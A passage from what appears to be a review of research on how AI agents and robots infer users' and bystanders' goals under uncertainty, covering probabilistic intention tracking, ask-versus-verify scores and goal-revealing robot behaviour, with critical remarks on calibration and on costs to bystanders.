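This is the most relevant of these studies for bystanders, because the person gives the system no instructions. In another test, Carol is planning a surprise party for her colleague Alice and tries to work out Alice's favourite food from four meals. Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but illness or a lack of choice leads her to eat something else at three of them. The combined system assigned a probability of 37% to her two true preferences. GPT-4o alone assigned them 5%, and 62% to hypotheses that she likes plain or comfort food. GPT-4o failed to account for her circumstances, much like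 the robot that inferred a shopper liked expensive peanuts.

Exact arithmetic doesn't correct bad likelihoods. Suppose five actions are equally probable under two goals, but the language model rates each of them twice as probable under the first. Multiplying these estimates turns even odds into 32 to 1, or 97%, in favor of the first goal. Matching an ideal model also doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated, since the ideal model used the same list of hypotheses and its own assumptions about how people walk.

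Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, connect the belief to the agent's next move. Before a conversation such as a negotiation, their system lists three to five intentions that the other person might have. It updates their probabilities after each remark and calculates

confidence = 1 − H / log k

where k is the number of intentions and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. With high confidence, the agent acts on the most likely intention. With low confidence, it tries to draw out more information, and in between it does some of both.

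The agent can't tell from this number whether the true intention is missing from such a short list. The number also depends on the length of the list. If the most likely intention has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, confidence is 0.64 with three intentions and 0.71 with five. An agent with a longer list can therefore reach its threshold for acting even though the most likely intention is no more probable.

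In 90 simulated conversations, the system raised a small model's overall social score from 3.13 to 3.45. An agent that knew the other person's true intention scored 3.38 overall but did better at achieving its own goal (7.62 against 7.32). Xia and colleagues attribute their system's higher overall score to its more exploratory behaviour. Part of the gain may instead come from the much larger GPT-4o, which estimated the intentions and their probabilities for the system but didn't help the agent that knew the truth. They didn't test whether the system's stated confidence matched how often the intention it rated most likely was correct.

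An agent's list of possible goals can also change during the conversation. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that current agents make confident assumptions early and fail to recover because they don't reliably track uncertainty about what the user wants. Their system proposes new sets of goals after each exchange and removes unlikely ones. For example, a shopper may first ask for cake ingredients, then add that the cake is for 12 people and must contain no dairy.

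One version ranks these sets in a tournament. A language model compares two sets at a time and judges which is more likely, given the conversation. The winner gets two points added to its win score, and the loser gets two added to its loss score. If the sets seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if they seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss. The system relies on a set if its share of wins is high and the variance of that share is low.

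Counting losses for two unlikely sets gives the system some chance of detecting that nothing on its list fits. But the variance shrinks with every comparison, even if the user has said nothing new. A set that wins 90 of 100 points looks much more certain than one that wins 9 of 10, although both results may come from the same few sentences. Ma and colleagues report better alignment with what users wanted in shopping, household and coding tasks, but their evidence covers only users, who take part in the conversation.

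### Asking the user or checking the world

An agent that knows it is uncertain still has to decide whether to ask the user or check the facts itself. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a later flight. The agent may book the wrong flight if it checks what is available without asking what "later" means, and it wastes her time if it asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. Of 19,022 cases of uncertainty from earlier customer-service runs, 89% concerned facts the agent could have checked and 11% concerned what the user wanted.

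Before each step, their system samples five interpretations of the user's goal, each without seeing the others. For each interpretation it then samples four possible next actions. It pools all the valid actions and calculates how probable each one is under each interpretation. Two scores follow:

asking score = H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution)

checking score = average of H(each distribution)

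The asking score is high when different interpretations lead to different actions. The checking score is high when the agent would be unsure what to do even if it knew the goal. If the asking score is above 0.25, the system asks the user. Otherwise, it looks up facts if the checking score is above 0.20 and acts if it is not. Asking comes first because what the agent needs to check may depend on what the user wants.

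Suppose that, of five interpretations of "later", three point with certainty to an evening flight and two to a flight the next day. The asking score is 0.67 and the checking score is 0, so the agent asks. If all five mean the evening but two bookings seem equally likely to be the one to change, the asking score is 0 and the checking score is 0.69, so the agent looks up the booking.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 165 retail and airline tasks with simulated customers. It raised average success from 17.4% to 28.2%, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method. It also reduced the number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3. A version that could only ask reached 25.2%, and one that could only check reached 22.9%. With a stronger model as the agent, the system raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. Computing the scores takes about 30 language model calls per decision.

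The asking score measures disagreement, so it can't detect an error that all the interpretations share. In the notes example, if all five samples accept the default, every distribution puts all its weight on granting full access. Both scores are then 0, as they would be if all five were right, and the agent shares the notes without asking.

Drawing more samples helps only if some of them avoid the mistake. If each sample independently has a 90% chance of missing the remark about the recipient, all five will miss it 59% of the time, and all twenty would miss it 12% of the time. But the samples come from one model given the same text. If that model always misses the remark, the samples will agree however many are drawn. Comparing the agent's choices with what users turned out to want, as in a reliability table, could expose the error.

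The thresholds also don't depend on what is at stake. Li and colleagues chose them to match labels of when an agent ought to ask, check or act, so the same 0.25 applies to opening a record and to cancelling a flight. One of the methods they compared, SABER, asks for the user's consent before actions that change something, which resembles the rule of pausing before irreversible steps. It succeeded in 20.9% of tasks and took 34.4 steps. But success rates count every failure equally, so they don't show whether asking for consent prevented the worst mistakes.

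All of this evidence concerns users. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a larger meeting room, and the only one it can offer is booked by another team, whose booking it has permission to move. Every interpretation of the request may lead to moving the booking, in which case the asking score is 0. Even if the agent did ask, the employee might not know whether the other team could manage elsewhere. The agent could look up how many people the other team has invited, but only if its designer has made other people's needs one of the things to check.

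### Drawing out a bystander's goal

When a robot can't ask a person what their goal is, it can act so that the person's next move reveals more about it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* defines critical decision points as situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot calculates how much the predicted actions differ for each pair of goals on its list, then adds up the differences. It plans several moves ahead, looking for actions that advance the task and lead the person to a point where this total is high.

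In the main experiment, a robot and a simulated person take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. The robot prefers steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water, over steps that would rule out more dishes, such as pouring an ingredient into a particular container. As the shared steps run out, the person has to take the ones that reveal the dish.

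A correct sequence took 18.7 steps on average. With this method, the pair needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that sought the most information and 11.0 for one that acted on its current belief. The robot usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through. In two demonstrations with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the person.

The method leaves the committing steps to the person while the robot keeps to the safe ones. This burden is small if the person wants the meal and would have taken those steps anyway. It is greater in the competitive experiment, a game of hide-and-seek. The seeking robot lets the hider see it, so that the hider flees toward a critical decision point. The robot then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. In trials with physical robots, again with a researcher controlling the hider, it caught the hider after 27 steps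 on average. A robot that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that simply approached took 24 more.

A bystander hasn't agreed to a shared task or a game. If the considerate agent with the key blocked her way to see whether she turned toward the factory, it would be using her time to get information. In the earlier example with the 20-step detour, finding out was worth up to 14 steps, so making her walk three extra steps could be justified if the agent counted them as its own. But four out of five bystanders in that example don't need the key and would walk the extra steps without benefiting, and the planner's formula has no separate term for inconveniencing them.

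The method does have one advantage for an overconfident agent, because the basic disagreement score depends on how people with different goals would act, whatever the robot currently believes. A robot that is 99% sure the woman wants tea would still recognise the kitchen as informative, because someone making tea goes to the kettle and someone fetching screws goes to the drawer. An agent that values information by how much it expects to learn would have almost no reason to look. But if the robot has listed tea as the only possible goal, it has no differing predictions to compare, and so no reason to watch what she does in the kitchen.
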